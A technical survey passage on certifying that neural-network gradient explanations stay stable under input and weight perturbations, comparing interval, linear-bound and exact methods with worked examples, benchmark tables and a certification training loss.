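where $n$ is the number of features. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it moves the explanation at least $\tau$ away from $v$. A *targeted* attack succeeds if it brings the explanation within $\tau$ of a vector $t$ that the attacker has chosen, such as a picture with one bright corner.

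To rule out untargeted attacks, we need the largest error in the box. Each term of the sum involves one feature, and the entries of a box vary independently, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. The square $(v'_i - v_i)^2$ grows with the distance from $v_i$, so its maximum is at whichever end of the range is farther away. The worst mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(v_i - \underline{v}_i,\; \overline{v}_i - v_i\right)^2 .$$

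Suppose the original gradient is $(1.0, 0.2)$ and the box is $[0.5, 1.4]\times[-0.1, 0.6]$. The endpoint farther from the original gradient is $0.5$ for the first feature and $0.6$ for the second, so the worst explanation is $(0.5, 0.6)$ and its error is $(0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.205$. Any threshold above 0.205 gives a certificate.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly chooses the upper end $\overline{v}_i$ in both of its cases, and would give the explanation $(1.4, 0.6)$ with an error of 0.16. At a threshold of 0.18, it would produce a certificate even though the box contains a point with an error of 0.205.

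The widths alone also give a valid bound, since no entry can change by more than the width of its range. But that bound is $(0.81 + 0.49)/2 = 0.65$, more than three times as large, so the endpoints of each range are worth keeping along with the widths.

For a targeted attack, we need the point of the box nearest to $t$. The terms separate again, so we can find each entry on its own. If $t_i$ lies inside its range, the nearest value is $t_i$. Otherwise it is the end of the range closer to $t_i$. The paper's formula for this case is correct. If the target is $(1, 1)$, the first entry is inside its range and the second entry's range ends at 0.6, so the nearest point is $(1, 0.6)$, with an error of 0.08. The certificate holds for any threshold below 0.08.

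### Signs and rankings

An error of 0.205 does not show which features changed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, object to scores of this kind because they reduce a whole image to one number, which a few unstable pixels can dominate. In the example, the box contains $(0.5, 0.6)$, where the second feature matters more than the first, and $(1.0, -0.1)$, where the second feature counts against the class instead of for it. A certificate with a threshold of 0.21 would allow both.

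We can work out how low the threshold would have to be. To change the sign of the second entry, an attacker has to move it by at least 0.2, which produces an error of at least $0.04/2 = 0.02$. To swap the order of the two features, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.8. Moving each entry by 0.4 does this with the smallest error, $(0.16+0.16)/2 = 0.16$. So an error below 0.02 guarantees that the sign is unchanged, and an error below 0.16 guarantees that the order is unchanged. These thresholds shrink as the number of features grows because the error is an average. In an image with 784 pixels, swapping the order of two pixels with the same gap takes an error of only $0.32/784$, or about 0.0004.

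Signs and rankings are easier to read directly from the box. A feature's sign is certain if its range excludes zero, as in the monotonicity test of Shi and colleagues.

Rankings usually use absolute values, so we first convert each range to a range of magnitudes. The upper limit $\overline{m}_i$ is the larger of $|\underline{v}_i|$ and $|\overline{v}_i|$. The lower limit $\underline{m}_i$ is the smaller of the two, or zero if the range contains zero. Feature $i$ certainly ranks above feature $j$ if $\underline{m}_i > \overline{m}_j$. In the example, the magnitudes lie in $[0.5, 1.4]$ and $[0, 0.6]$, which overlap, so the bounds don't determine the order.

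Often the user only needs to know which features are among the top $k$:

- Feature $i$ is certainly in the top $k$ if fewer than $k$ other features have $\overline{m}_j \ge \underline{m}_i$.
- It is certainly outside if at least $k$ other features have $\underline{m}_j > \overline{m}_i$.
- Otherwise the box does not settle the question.

Anani and colleagues use a statistical method to produce maps with the same three labels. The labels also give a lower bound on the *top-k intersection*, the fraction of the original top $k$ features that stay in the top $k$ after a perturbation. This bound is the number of those features that are certain to stay, divided by $k$.

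These conditions fit some of Wicker and colleagues' experiments better than the mean squared error does. On two financial datasets, their attacker succeeds by making gender one of the five most important features by magnitude. Ruling that out requires five other features whose lower limits on magnitude all exceed gender's upper limit.

Bounds on feature importance can establish which features are in the top set without establishing their order. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, give an example with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. They keep the structure of a decision tree fixed and ask how much the Shapley values could change if the training data had contained a few more unlabelled examples. For one patient whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, the magnitude ranges were $[0.133, 0.141]$ for blood glucose, $[0.122,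 0.135]$ for body-mass index and $[0.053, 0.073]$ for age. The first two ranges overlap, so either feature could be the most important, but both ranges lie above those of age and every other feature, so these two are certain to be the top two.

### Bounding a difference in one pass

Two features whose attribution ranges overlap may still be unable to swap ranks. Zhu and colleagues point out that the limits of the two ranges may occur under different conditions, so comparing separate intervals can mislead. They recommend bounding the difference between the two attributions instead. In a tree with a fixed structure, each Shapley value is a linear function of the leaf values, so the difference is also linear and the same method bounds it. Zhu and colleagues leave a detailed study of this to future work and compare separate intervals in their experiments.

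The idea carries over to gradients if linear bounds replace the exact linear formula. Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

and all inputs within 0.2 of $(1,1)$ in each coordinate. The first neuron is always on. The second is unstable, with slope $s$, so the gradient is $(2+3s,\; 1+3s)$ and the box is $[2,5]\times[1,4]$. Subtracting the ranges gives $[-2, 4]$ for $g_1 - g_2$, which leaves the order open. The true difference is $(2+3s) - (1+3s) = 1$ for every $s$, so the first feature always ranks higher.

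A single linear pass finds this, because the difference is a Jacobian-vector product in the direction $(1,-1)$. The pass starts from the difference of the two features' first-layer weight columns, $(2,1) - (1,1) = (1, 0)$, so the unstable neuron's slope is multiplied by zero. With separate passes, the method sets $s = 0$ for the lower limit of $g_1$ and $s = 1$ for the upper limit of $g_2$, although no single input has both slopes.

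If the entries are ranked by magnitude, two passes are enough. The conditions $g_1 - g_2 > 0$ and $g_1 + g_2 > 0$ are together equivalent to $g_1 > |g_2|$, so the test does not require the sign of $g_2$. If $g_1$ is negative, the same test works with all signs reversed.

A complete ranking of $n$ features needs only the $n-1$ comparisons between neighbours, because the rest follow from them. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes *k-stability*, the length of the longest top part of a ranking in which each feature differs from the next by more than a threshold. Checking neighbours is enough for one fixed explanation because the order is already known. Over a region, however, a feature from far down the list could overtake the top $k$, so a certificate for the top $k$ also has to compare the $k$-th feature with every feature below it. Most of these comparisons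 will already follow from the box, and only pairs whose ranges overlap need a joint bound.

### Bounding the total change directly

Total change can benefit from a joint bound as well. Shi and colleagues bound the sum of absolute gradient entries by replacing each $|J_i|$ with a straight line above it and then propagating the resulting linear function backwards. For an explanation, the relevant quantity is $|J_i - v_i|$, the distance from the original gradient. This is still a convex function of $J_i$, so the line through its values at the two ends of the range lies above it everywhere in between:

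$$|J_i - v_i| \;\le\; (v_i - \underline{v}_i) + \frac{\overline{v}_i + \underline{v}_i - 2v_i}{\overline{v}_i - \underline{v}_i}\,(J_i - \underline{v}_i).$$

If the range has zero width, the entry cannot change and its term is zero. Adding the lines for all features gives one linear function of the gradient, and an upper bound on that function bounds the total change.

The gain is visible in a network with two unstable neurons,

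$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1),$$

over the inputs within 0.2 of $(-0.1, -0.1)$. (Neurons that are always on can supply the linear part.) The gradient is $(3 + 2s_1 - s_2,\; 2 + 2s_2 - s_1)$. At the centre both neurons are off, so $v = (3, 2)$, and the box is $[2,5]\times[1,4]$. Each entry can move by 2, so the box gives a total change of 4. The lines are $1 + (J_1 - 2)/3$ and $1 + (J_2 - 1)/3$, and their sum is

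$$2 + \frac{J_1 + J_2 - 3}{3} = 2 + \frac{2 + s_1 + s_2}{3} \;\le\; \frac{10}{3} .$$

The true maximum is 3, because the first entry rises by 2 only when the second falls by 1, and vice versa. The joint bound removes two thirds of the excess.

Squares are also convex, so the same construction works for the mean squared error. Here it gives a bound of 3, compared with 4 from the box and a true value of 2.5. The joint bound is never worse than the box bound, because a line segment never rises above the larger of its two end values.

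### Cosine similarity

Mean squared error depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. *Cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{\sum_i v_i v'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i'^2}},$$

depends only on direction. It is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) offers a reason to prefer it. Kendall's rank correlation measures how many pairs of features keep their order, and under the paper's assumption, a perturbed explanation with a higher cosine similarity to the original also has a higher expected rank correlation. That is a statement about averages. The vectors $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.99995 and rank their features in opposite orders.

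The appendix of Wicker and colleagues describes a cosine certificate, but it can't be used as printed. The formula omits the squares under the roots, so its denominator is zero for $(1,-1)$. The accompanying text minimises the cosine for a targeted attack, although a targeted attacker wants to maximise it. It also divides the smallest numerator by the smallest norm, but when the numerator is positive, dividing by the largest norm gives the smallest ratio. In the running example, this method gives a minimum of 0.94 for the cosine with the original gradient, but the cosine at $(0.5, 0.6)$ is 0.778.

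A sound lower bound can follow the same approach, using the correct endpoint of each range. The smallest numerator is the sum over $i$ of the smaller of $v_i\underline{v}_i$ and $v_i\overline{v}_i$, and the largest norm of $v'$ uses the larger magnitude in each range. If the smallest numerator is positive, dividing it by this largest norm and by the norm of $v$ gives a valid bound. If it is negative, the bound must use the smallest norm of $v'$ instead. For the running example, the numerator is $0.5 - 0.02 = 0.48$ and the largest norm is $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.523$, which gives a bound of 0.309. This bound is valid but very loose, because the numerator and the norm reach their worst values at different corners.

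A better bound uses the mean squared error. Let $r$ be the largest distance $\|v' - v\|$ in the box, so that $r^2$ is $n$ times the worst mean squared error. If $r < \|v\|$, the direction that deviates most from $v$ is the one that just touches the ball of radius $r$ around $v$. The sine of that angle is $r/\|v\|$, so

$$\cos(v, v') \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{r^2}{\|v\|^2}} .$$

With $r^2 = 0.41$ and $\|v\|^2 = 1.04$, this gives 0.7783, while the true minimum over the box is 0.7784. The two values are this close because the corner $(0.5,0.6)$ happens to lie almost exactly at the point of contact.

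The bound fails if the gradient can grow a lot without turning much. But cosine doesn't depend on length, so the ball can be centred at any positive multiple of $v$. For $v = (1,1)$ and the box $[0.9, 5]\times[0.9, 5]$, a ball around $v$ gives no useful bound, while a ball around $3v$ guarantees a cosine of at least 0.714, compared with a true minimum of 0.821.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) also turns a limit on distance into a limit on angle, for explanations averaged over random noise. It takes a shift perpendicular to the original explanation as the worst case, which gives the bound $\|v\|/\sqrt{\|v\|^2 + r^2}$. In the running example this bound is 0.847, which the point $(0.5, 0.6)$ violates. An attacker can produce a larger angle with a shift that slants backward and so also shortens the vector. Solving the derivative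 condition in the paper's proof gives this shift rather than the perpendicular one.

With the correct formula, a guarantee of 0.8 becomes 0.66. A guarantee below about 0.707 disappears entirely, because $r$ is then larger than $\|v\|$ and a shift of that length can point the explanation in any direction. The lower bounds that Wang and Kong report for fixed perturbation sizes on MNIST and ImageNet are all below 0.65. None of their 200,000 attacked images per setting violated the bounds, but this doesn't prove that the bounds hold.

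The cosine is easier to handle exactly for targeted attacks, because the vectors whose cosine with $t$ is at least some positive number form a convex cone, and checking whether a box intersects a convex cone is a standard convex optimisation problem. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to leave a cone, and the region outside a cone isn't convex, so the exact check is harder.

### What the threshold means

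Multiplying every output of a network by 0.1 leaves the predicted classes and the signs and ranking of the features unchanged, but shrinks every gradient entry of a score, and every width, tenfold. The running example becomes $(0.1, 0.02)$ with the box $[0.05, 0.14]\times[-0.01, 0.06]$, and the worst mean squared error falls from 0.205 to 0.00205. With a tolerance of 0.1 per feature, the rescaled network passes certification and the original fails by a wide margin, although the rescaled network's explanations are no more stable. Comparing widths between two networks therefore also requires accounting for the size of their gradients.

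Signs, rankings and cosine similarity do not have this problem. Neither do the normalised magnitudes that Ghorbani and colleagues use. Their bounds are easy to compute, because a feature's share of the total rises with its own magnitude and falls with the others. The exact limits over the box are

$$\frac{\underline{m}_i}{\underline{m}_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\overline{m}_j} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\overline{m}_i}{\overline{m}_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\underline{m}_j},$$

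as long as the denominators are not zero. In the example, the first feature's share is 83% at the original input and can be anything from 45% to 100% in the box. A tolerance of ten percentage points would mean the same thing for every network.

Wicker and colleagues chose their thresholds for handwritten digits by visual inspection. Their targets were 20 masks, each with a five-by-five block of ones near a corner and zeros elsewhere, and the threshold was 0.04. An explanation of all zeros differs from each mask by $25/784 \approx 0.032$, so it would count as a successful attack on all 20 targets. An explanation equal to the mask multiplied by 2.2 would differ by about 0.046 and count as a failed attack, although it highlights exactly the pixels the attacker wanted. Rescaling the explanations to a common length before comparing them removes both problems.

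For untargeted attacks on the same digits, they divide the norm of the worst explanation by the norm of the original and set the threshold at 2.0. Rescaling the outputs doesn't change this ratio. But it compares only lengths, so an explanation that reverses every sign has a ratio of 1 and passes. Their plot's caption describes a different quantity, the average width divided by the size of the gradient, which would at least reflect the reversal.

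Excluding one target is also much weaker than proving stability. Even if no input in the region can move the explanation into a corner, some input may still move it to the centre or change its sign everywhere. In the running example, the target $(1,1)$ has a certificate at a threshold of 0.05, yet the box contains $(0.6, 0.6)$, which gives the two features equal importance, as the target does. An untargeted certificate covers all distant targets. If the explanation always stays within a distance $r$ of the original $v$, it stays at least $\|t - v\| - r$ away from any target $t$, including untested ones.

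## How loose the bounds are and what they cost

A gradient box can be too wide even when the explanation is perfectly stable. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the section on linear bounds equals $x$, so its derivative is always 1. The chain rule gives it as $s_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two neurons. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, both neurons are unstable, so interval arithmetic and the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues both return $[0,1]+[0,1]=[0,2]$, which has width 2 although the true width is 0.

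Shrinking the region doesn't help as long as it contains zero. Even when the region is $[-0.001, 0.001]$, both neurons are still unstable and the box is still $[0,2]$.

As in the hand-worked network, splitting helps only if the method applies the split to both neurons. Fixing $s_1$ alone gives the intervals $[1,2]$ and $[0,1]$, which together still cover $[0,2]$. Restricting $x$ to one side of zero and recomputing both pre-activation ranges fixes both slopes, so each half gives exactly 1.

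### Slopes that ignore the input

The bounds in this example are loose because the methods do not account for how the slopes depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues write the problem as maximising and minimising each Jacobian entry over the slopes, with each slope varying independently within its own range. This allows combinations of slopes that no input can produce. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, solving this problem exactly already gives $[0,2]$, so a tighter relaxation of the individual products could not improve the bounds.

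Interval bounds are even looser because they also treat shared terms as independent. In the hand-worked network, this error alone doubled the width, and linear bounds removed it completely. Linear bounds can do this whenever the shared terms cancel in the backward pass, but they cannot capture a relation between two slopes that exists only because both depend on the input.

The cost of free slopes depends on how many neurons are unstable. Take the average of many pairs like the one above, with their kinks at different points $c_k$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$:

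$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c_k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c_k - x)\big].$$

Each pair equals $x - c_k$, so the derivative is again 1 everywhere. For inputs within $r$ of zero, only the pairs whose kink lies in that region are unstable, and they are a fraction $r$ of all pairs. The derivative bound is $[0,2]$ for each unstable pair and exactly 1 for the others, so the resulting box is $[1-r,\,1+r]$.

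Halving the radius therefore halves the computed width, although the true width is zero at every radius. This is why dividing the input region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. But the amount of computation grows quickly, because halving the range of every feature produces $2^n$ pieces for $n$ features.

### Boxes around scattered gradients

Away from the kinks, a ReLU network has only finitely many different gradients in a bounded region, so the reachable explanations are isolated points. The box also includes all the space between them. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the only gradients are $(4,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, but the box is a square with sides of length 3.

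Bounding each gradient entry separately loses no precision if the certificate concerns one feature at a time, because the limits of each entry can still be exact. It can lose a lot if the certificate combines all the features, as the mean squared error does. For a rough estimate, suppose that $k$ neurons are unstable and that switching any one of them adds $+1$ or $-1$, at random, to each of the $n$ gradient entries. If $n$ is much larger than $k$, the contributions of different neurons are nearly perpendicular, so even switching all $k$ neurons moves the gradient by only about $\sqrt{kn}$.

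The box is computed using the worst combination of neurons for each entry separately. About half of the neurons raise a given entry and half lower it, so each entry can move by about $k/2$, and the farthest corner of the box is about $(k/2)\sqrt{n}$ away. The box therefore overstates the distance by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k}/2$. With 100 unstable neurons, the distance is overstated by a factor of 5 and the mean squared error by a factor of 25. The weights of a trained network are not random, so the real factor will differ, but it should grow with the number of unstable neurons for the same reason.

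Shi and colleagues expect their method's bounds to be much looser for the Euclidean norm than for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Jacobian, because linear propagation bounds each quantity separately.

### How depth multiplies the error

Chaining $H$ identity pairs, so that each pair receives the output of the one before, gives a deep network that still computes $x$. In every layer after the first, the two pre-activations are $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the previous pair. Both range from $-1$ to $1$, so every neuron in the network is unstable.

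In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the incoming derivative by $s_1 + s_2$, which the method bounds only to $[0,2]$. After $H$ layers the box is $[0, 2^H]$, so for ten layers it is $[0, 1024]$, while the true derivative is 1. Linear bounds give the same box because the incoming derivatives never change sign, and for such derivatives the upper line is the derivative itself.

The crudest known bound is also $2^H$ here. It takes the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of each weight matrix and multiplies these sums together. The largest sum is 1 for the first matrix and 2 for each of the $H$ later ones.

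Splitting the input once, at zero, removes the whole error. For positive $x$, an interval forward pass is enough to establish that one neuron in each layer is on and the other is off, so every slope is fixed and the box is $[1,1]$. A method that fixes only the slope of the neuron it splits gets almost none of this benefit.

Depth has a less stark effect in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared the certified radii that RecurJac and Fast-Lip give for the predictions of handwritten-digit networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 images. RecurJac, which combines layers before taking the worst case, had a larger advantage in the deeper networks. For networks trained on attacked images, with the second most likely class as the attacker's target, its radius was 20% larger than Fast-Lip's with three layers and 74% larger with four. For normally trained networks, the advantage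 rose from 25% to 31%.

### Small networks with a known answer

The looseness of a bound is measurable only where an exact method can finish. Shi and colleagues provide such a test with small ReLU networks that classify artificial data with 16 input features. They bounded the local Lipschitz constant, which here is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries for any class, around one data point. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, they varied the radius of the region:

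| Radius | Exact value (LipMIP) | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

At the smallest radius, all the methods agree to two decimals, probably because very few neurons are unstable. At 0.05, the linear bound is still within 2% of the exact value. At larger radii, the bounds rise much faster than the exact value did between the two smallest radii.

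At a radius of 0.2, the linear bound is looser than the product of the layer norms, which is 33.02 for this network and holds for every input. LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant by *semidefinite programming* (optimisation over matrices), gives 27.27, also for every input. Shi and colleagues include that figure only for reference, because LipSDP uses the Euclidean norm and they had to multiply its result by the square root of the number of features. The figure is still a valid upper bound, and it is lower than the branching result of 32.70.

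At radius 0.2, the true constant is at most 27.27 and, assuming that all four regions have the same centre, at least 15.71, because the largest region contains the one with radius 0.05. The linear bound is therefore between about 1.5 and 2.6 times the true value. A program that needs only a Lipschitz constant should also compute a global bound and keep the smaller number, since the product of norms takes almost no time to compute.

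The same experiments varied network size at a radius of 0.1. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, the linear bound was 12.28, and branching reached the exact constant of 12.13 in about eight seconds. With 128 neurons, the linear bound was 35.66, and a minute of branching lowered it to 28.69, so the linear bound was at least 24% too high.

Depth had a stronger effect, especially on RecurJac. In a four-layer network with an exact value of 12.32, RecurJac's bound was 13% too high and the linear bound was 7% too high. No exact value is available for an eight-layer network, but branching showed that the constant is at most 30.32. RecurJac's bound was 195.16, which is at least 6.4 times the true constant and higher than even the product of norms, 180.87. The linear bound without branching was 35.64. Zhang and colleagues found RecurJac far below the product of norms on all their networks, including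 ones with ten layers, so the ranking of the two depends on the network.

### Image networks

Shi and colleagues then computed bounds for image classifiers and averaged them over the first 100 test images of each dataset. They trained the networks in the ordinary way, without trying to make them easy to certify.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
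| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5.0 s |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 29.8 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4-layer convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95.4 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137.0 s |

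Linear bounds beat RecurJac in every row, by a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network and 28 on the largest TinyImageNet network. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues had to reimplement RecurJac's relaxation in their own program because the original program could not handle these networks.

They used branching only on MNIST, with a limit of 60 seconds. On the fully connected network, it lowered the bound from 688 to 397 in an average of 52 seconds. On the convolutional network, it used the full 60 seconds and lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, or about a quarter of one percent. When they retrained each network from five random starting points, branching lowered the average bound from 734 to 423 for the fully connected network and from 4,896 to 4,879 for the convolutional one.

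The size of the two networks explains much of the difference. The fully connected network has 20 neurons in each hidden layer, while the convolutional one has about 9,000 hidden neurons in total, according to its published layer sizes. A program that could bound 1,000 cases per second would finish 60,000 in a minute, which is enough to fix about 16 neurons in each case, since $2^{16}$ is 65,536. If thousands of neurons are unstable, fixing the slopes of 16 hardly tightens the bound. The small gain therefore doesn't show whether 5,473 is close to the true value.

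Branching with looser bounds is less efficient. LipBaB, which splits the region but bounds each case with intervals, reached a bound of 948 on the fully connected network after 63 seconds, while linear bounds without branching reached 688 in five seconds. LipMIP's bound was still 14,219, more than four times the product of norms, when its 120-second limit expired. Neither LipBaB nor LipMIP returned a valid bound for the convolutional network.

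For the deeper CIFAR-10 network, the bounds are too loose to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a total of 1,049,448 allows an average absolute gradient entry of about 342, compared with 0.5 for the fully connected MNIST network after branching. Shi and colleagues do not state the radius of the regions for the image datasets, so the figures are best used to compare methods on the same network.

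### From Lipschitz constants to explanation widths

All of these benchmarks measure the size of the gradient, but certifying stability requires the width of the range of values it can take. By the $2L$ limit from the first section, a bound of 397 on the MNIST network means the explanation can change by up to 794 in total, or about one unit per pixel.

Comparing methods by their limits on the gradient's size can hide differences between them when part of the gradient stays fixed over the region. Suppose one gradient entry lies between 99 and 101, intervals bound it by $[95,105]$, and linear bounds give $[98,102]$. The limits on its size, 105 and 102, differ by only 3%. The widths are 10 and 4, so the linear bounds are two and a half times as tight for a certificate. The improvements Shi and colleagues report could therefore understate the benefit for explanations.

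This question remains open because none of the experiments compares interval and linear bounds on the gradient widths of the same network. Wicker and colleagues report widths but compute them only with intervals, while Shi and colleagues compare several bounding methods but report norms. The closest substitute is the test of monotonicity on census data by Shi and colleagues, which depends on the lower limits of single gradient entries. Besides the features already discussed, linear bounds proved a positive influence of education in 58% of the examples and of capital losses in 7%, compared with 55% and 4% for RecurJac, on a network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. The test leaves out plain intervals. It also varies one feature over its full range, whereas an explanation certificate usually lets every feature vary by a small amount, so the difference between the methods could be larger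 or smaller for certificates.

The true values are unknown for all the image networks in the table. One upper bound can show how loose another is only if it is smaller. Branching proved that the linear bound of 688 was at least 73% too high on average, but there is no comparable result for the convolutional networks. Lower bounds would help and are easy to get. The gradient at any input in the region gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the difference between two gradients gives one on the widths. Shi and colleagues report no such lower bounds for their image networks.

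Attacks on explanations search for these differences, so they could supply the missing lower bounds. But Wicker and colleagues report how many attacks cross a threshold, not how far each gradient entry moved. Reporting the widest range an attack reaches for each feature, alongside the computed box, would give lower and upper limits on the true width.

*Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* (Piat, Fadili and colleagues, 2022) proposes avoiding the problem by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. The same idea would work for explanations. In the chain of identity pairs, the true width is zero by construction, so any width a method reports is error. A useful test set would need networks that resemble trained ones more closely, since an artificial network can make some methods look better or worse than they are.

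### What each method costs

Interval bounds take by far the least computation. Wicker and colleagues put it at four forward passes through the network. With fixed weights, each layer needs one matrix product for the centres of the intervals and one for the radii, both on the way forward and on the way back. The total doesn't depend on the number of features, because a single backward pass bounds every entry of the gradient. Certificates against weight changes should take about twice as much computation, since the centre-and-radius rule needs four products per layer in each direction, instead of two, when both factors are intervals.

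Fast-Lip and RecurJac take somewhat more computation. Zhang and colleagues timed both on a ten-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 7,808 hidden neurons, using one processor core. Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds to compute one local Lipschitz constant. RecurJac took 10.5 seconds, or 4.4 times as long, well below the theoretical limit of 10 times for ten layers. The forward order, which needs a separate run for every input feature, took one hour, and a variant meant to save memory took five hours.

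The amount of computation linear bounds require depends on how many quantities need a bound. An interval pass carries two numbers for each quantity and computes a whole layer at once. A linear bound needs a separate set of coefficients for each quantity, which the method carries back through all the earlier steps. To explain one class with the MNIST convolutional network, the program must compute upper and lower bounds for more than 18,000 quantities: about 9,000 pre-activations, nearly as many intermediate derivatives, and 784 gradient entries. A graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel.

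Convolutional layers make this practical, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. In the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the second layer has 25,088 neurons and the first has 28,800, so a full table of coefficients between them would have about 720 million entries. But each second-layer neuron uses only 288 first-layer outputs, or 1% of them. Shi and colleagues use a library that exploits this structure. The original RecurJac program does not, so they had to convert the convolutional MNIST network into an equivalent fully connected one before running RecurJac on it. RecurJac then took 115 seconds, compared with 8 for linear bounds. On the small fully connected network, RecurJac was faster, taking 0.2 seconds compared with 5 for linear bounds.

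The number of classes probably affects the running time too. The four-layer TinyImageNet network took more than eight times as long as the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes instead of 10, and the Lipschitz constant in these tests covers all of them. An explanation usually concerns only the predicted class, so a certificate would avoid most of the work on the Jacobian, but not the work on the pre-activations. TinyImageNet's images are also larger, at 64 by 64 pixels, which accounts for some of the extra time.

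Branching multiplies this computation by the number of cases, and choosing which neuron to split adds more. For certified predictions, a widely used strategy estimates the benefit of a split by computing extra bounds, whose number grows with the number of layers. De Palma and colleagues replace it with a score that reuses information from the previous bound and takes as much computation as one gradient, and they report splits of comparable quality.

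Each prediction is also allowed up to 1,800 seconds. Bounding the explanation for a 784-pixel image could take far longer, because it needs 1,568 separate searches, one for the lower and one for the upper bound at each pixel. At 1,800 seconds each, these would take almost 33 days. If the searches instead share one pool of cases, each case has to be used for many bounds at once, and splitting a case to tighten one bound may not tighten the others.

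Exact solvers slow down abruptly as the network or the radius grows. On the artificial data, Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP took 16 seconds for the three-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer at a radius of 0.1. With 64 neurons it did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and the upper bound it had reached by then, 102.64, was about three times the product of norms. On this wider network, the time rose from 8 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 404 seconds at 0.05. When an exact solver may have to stop early, a fast method is worth running alongside it.

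### The largest networks so far

| Method | Largest network in these tests | Input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Wicker and colleagues) | convolutional, over 500,000 parameters | up to 2,352 features | about four forward passes |
| RecurJac (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 fully connected layers, 7,808 hidden neurons | 3,072 features | 10.5 s on one core |
| Linear bounds (Shi and colleagues) | 6-layer convolutional, about 94,000 hidden neurons | CIFAR-10, 3,072 features | 29.8 s |
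| Linear bounds with branching (Shi and colleagues) | 4-layer convolutional, about 9,000 hidden neurons | MNIST, 784 features | stopped at 60 s |
| LipMIP, run to completion (Shi and colleagues) | 3 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer, radius 0.05 | 16 features | 404 s |

Only the interval results in this table certify explanations, and Wicker and colleagues obtained useful certificates almost entirely on networks they had trained for the purpose. The linear bounds ran on larger networks, but the boxes they returned were not always useful, as the value of 1,049,448 shows.

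Recent work has reduced the time needed to bound the Lipschitz constants of deeper networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2026) breaks one large semidefinite program into a sequence of small ones, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A faster variant solves each small problem with a formula and is almost instantaneous. Some of the algorithms also use information about the input region to tighten the bound. Because they produce a strict upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rather than a range for each gradient entry, they can limit the total change of an explanation through the factor of $2L$ but cannot establish the sign or rank of a feature.

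Shi and colleagues say their method still has difficulty with residual networks that have tens of convolutional layers and classify full ImageNet pictures. Wicker and colleagues could not certify VGG-16, which Dombrowski and colleagues attacked successfully in 2019, and they attribute the failure to approximation error, which becomes so large in a network of that size that the bounds certify nothing. Running time is not the main obstacle, since four forward passes through VGG-16 take very little time.

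## Training networks whose gradients can be certified

Normally trained networks rarely pass interval certification, so Wicker and colleagues train networks to pass it. The limits of a gradient box are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can narrow the box while reducing the classification error. Training this way produced certificates on all six datasets they tried and reduced accuracy by between 0 and 20%.

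### The gradient certification loss

The method adds the widths of the gradient box to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradCert}} = \mathcal{L}\big(f^{\theta}(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_i \delta_i^{\text{cert}} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta_i^{\text{cert}}$ is the computed width of the $i$-th gradient entry around the training input $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The box covers all inputs within a training radius $\epsilon_t$ of $x$ and all networks whose weights differ from $\theta$ by at most a fraction $\gamma_t$.

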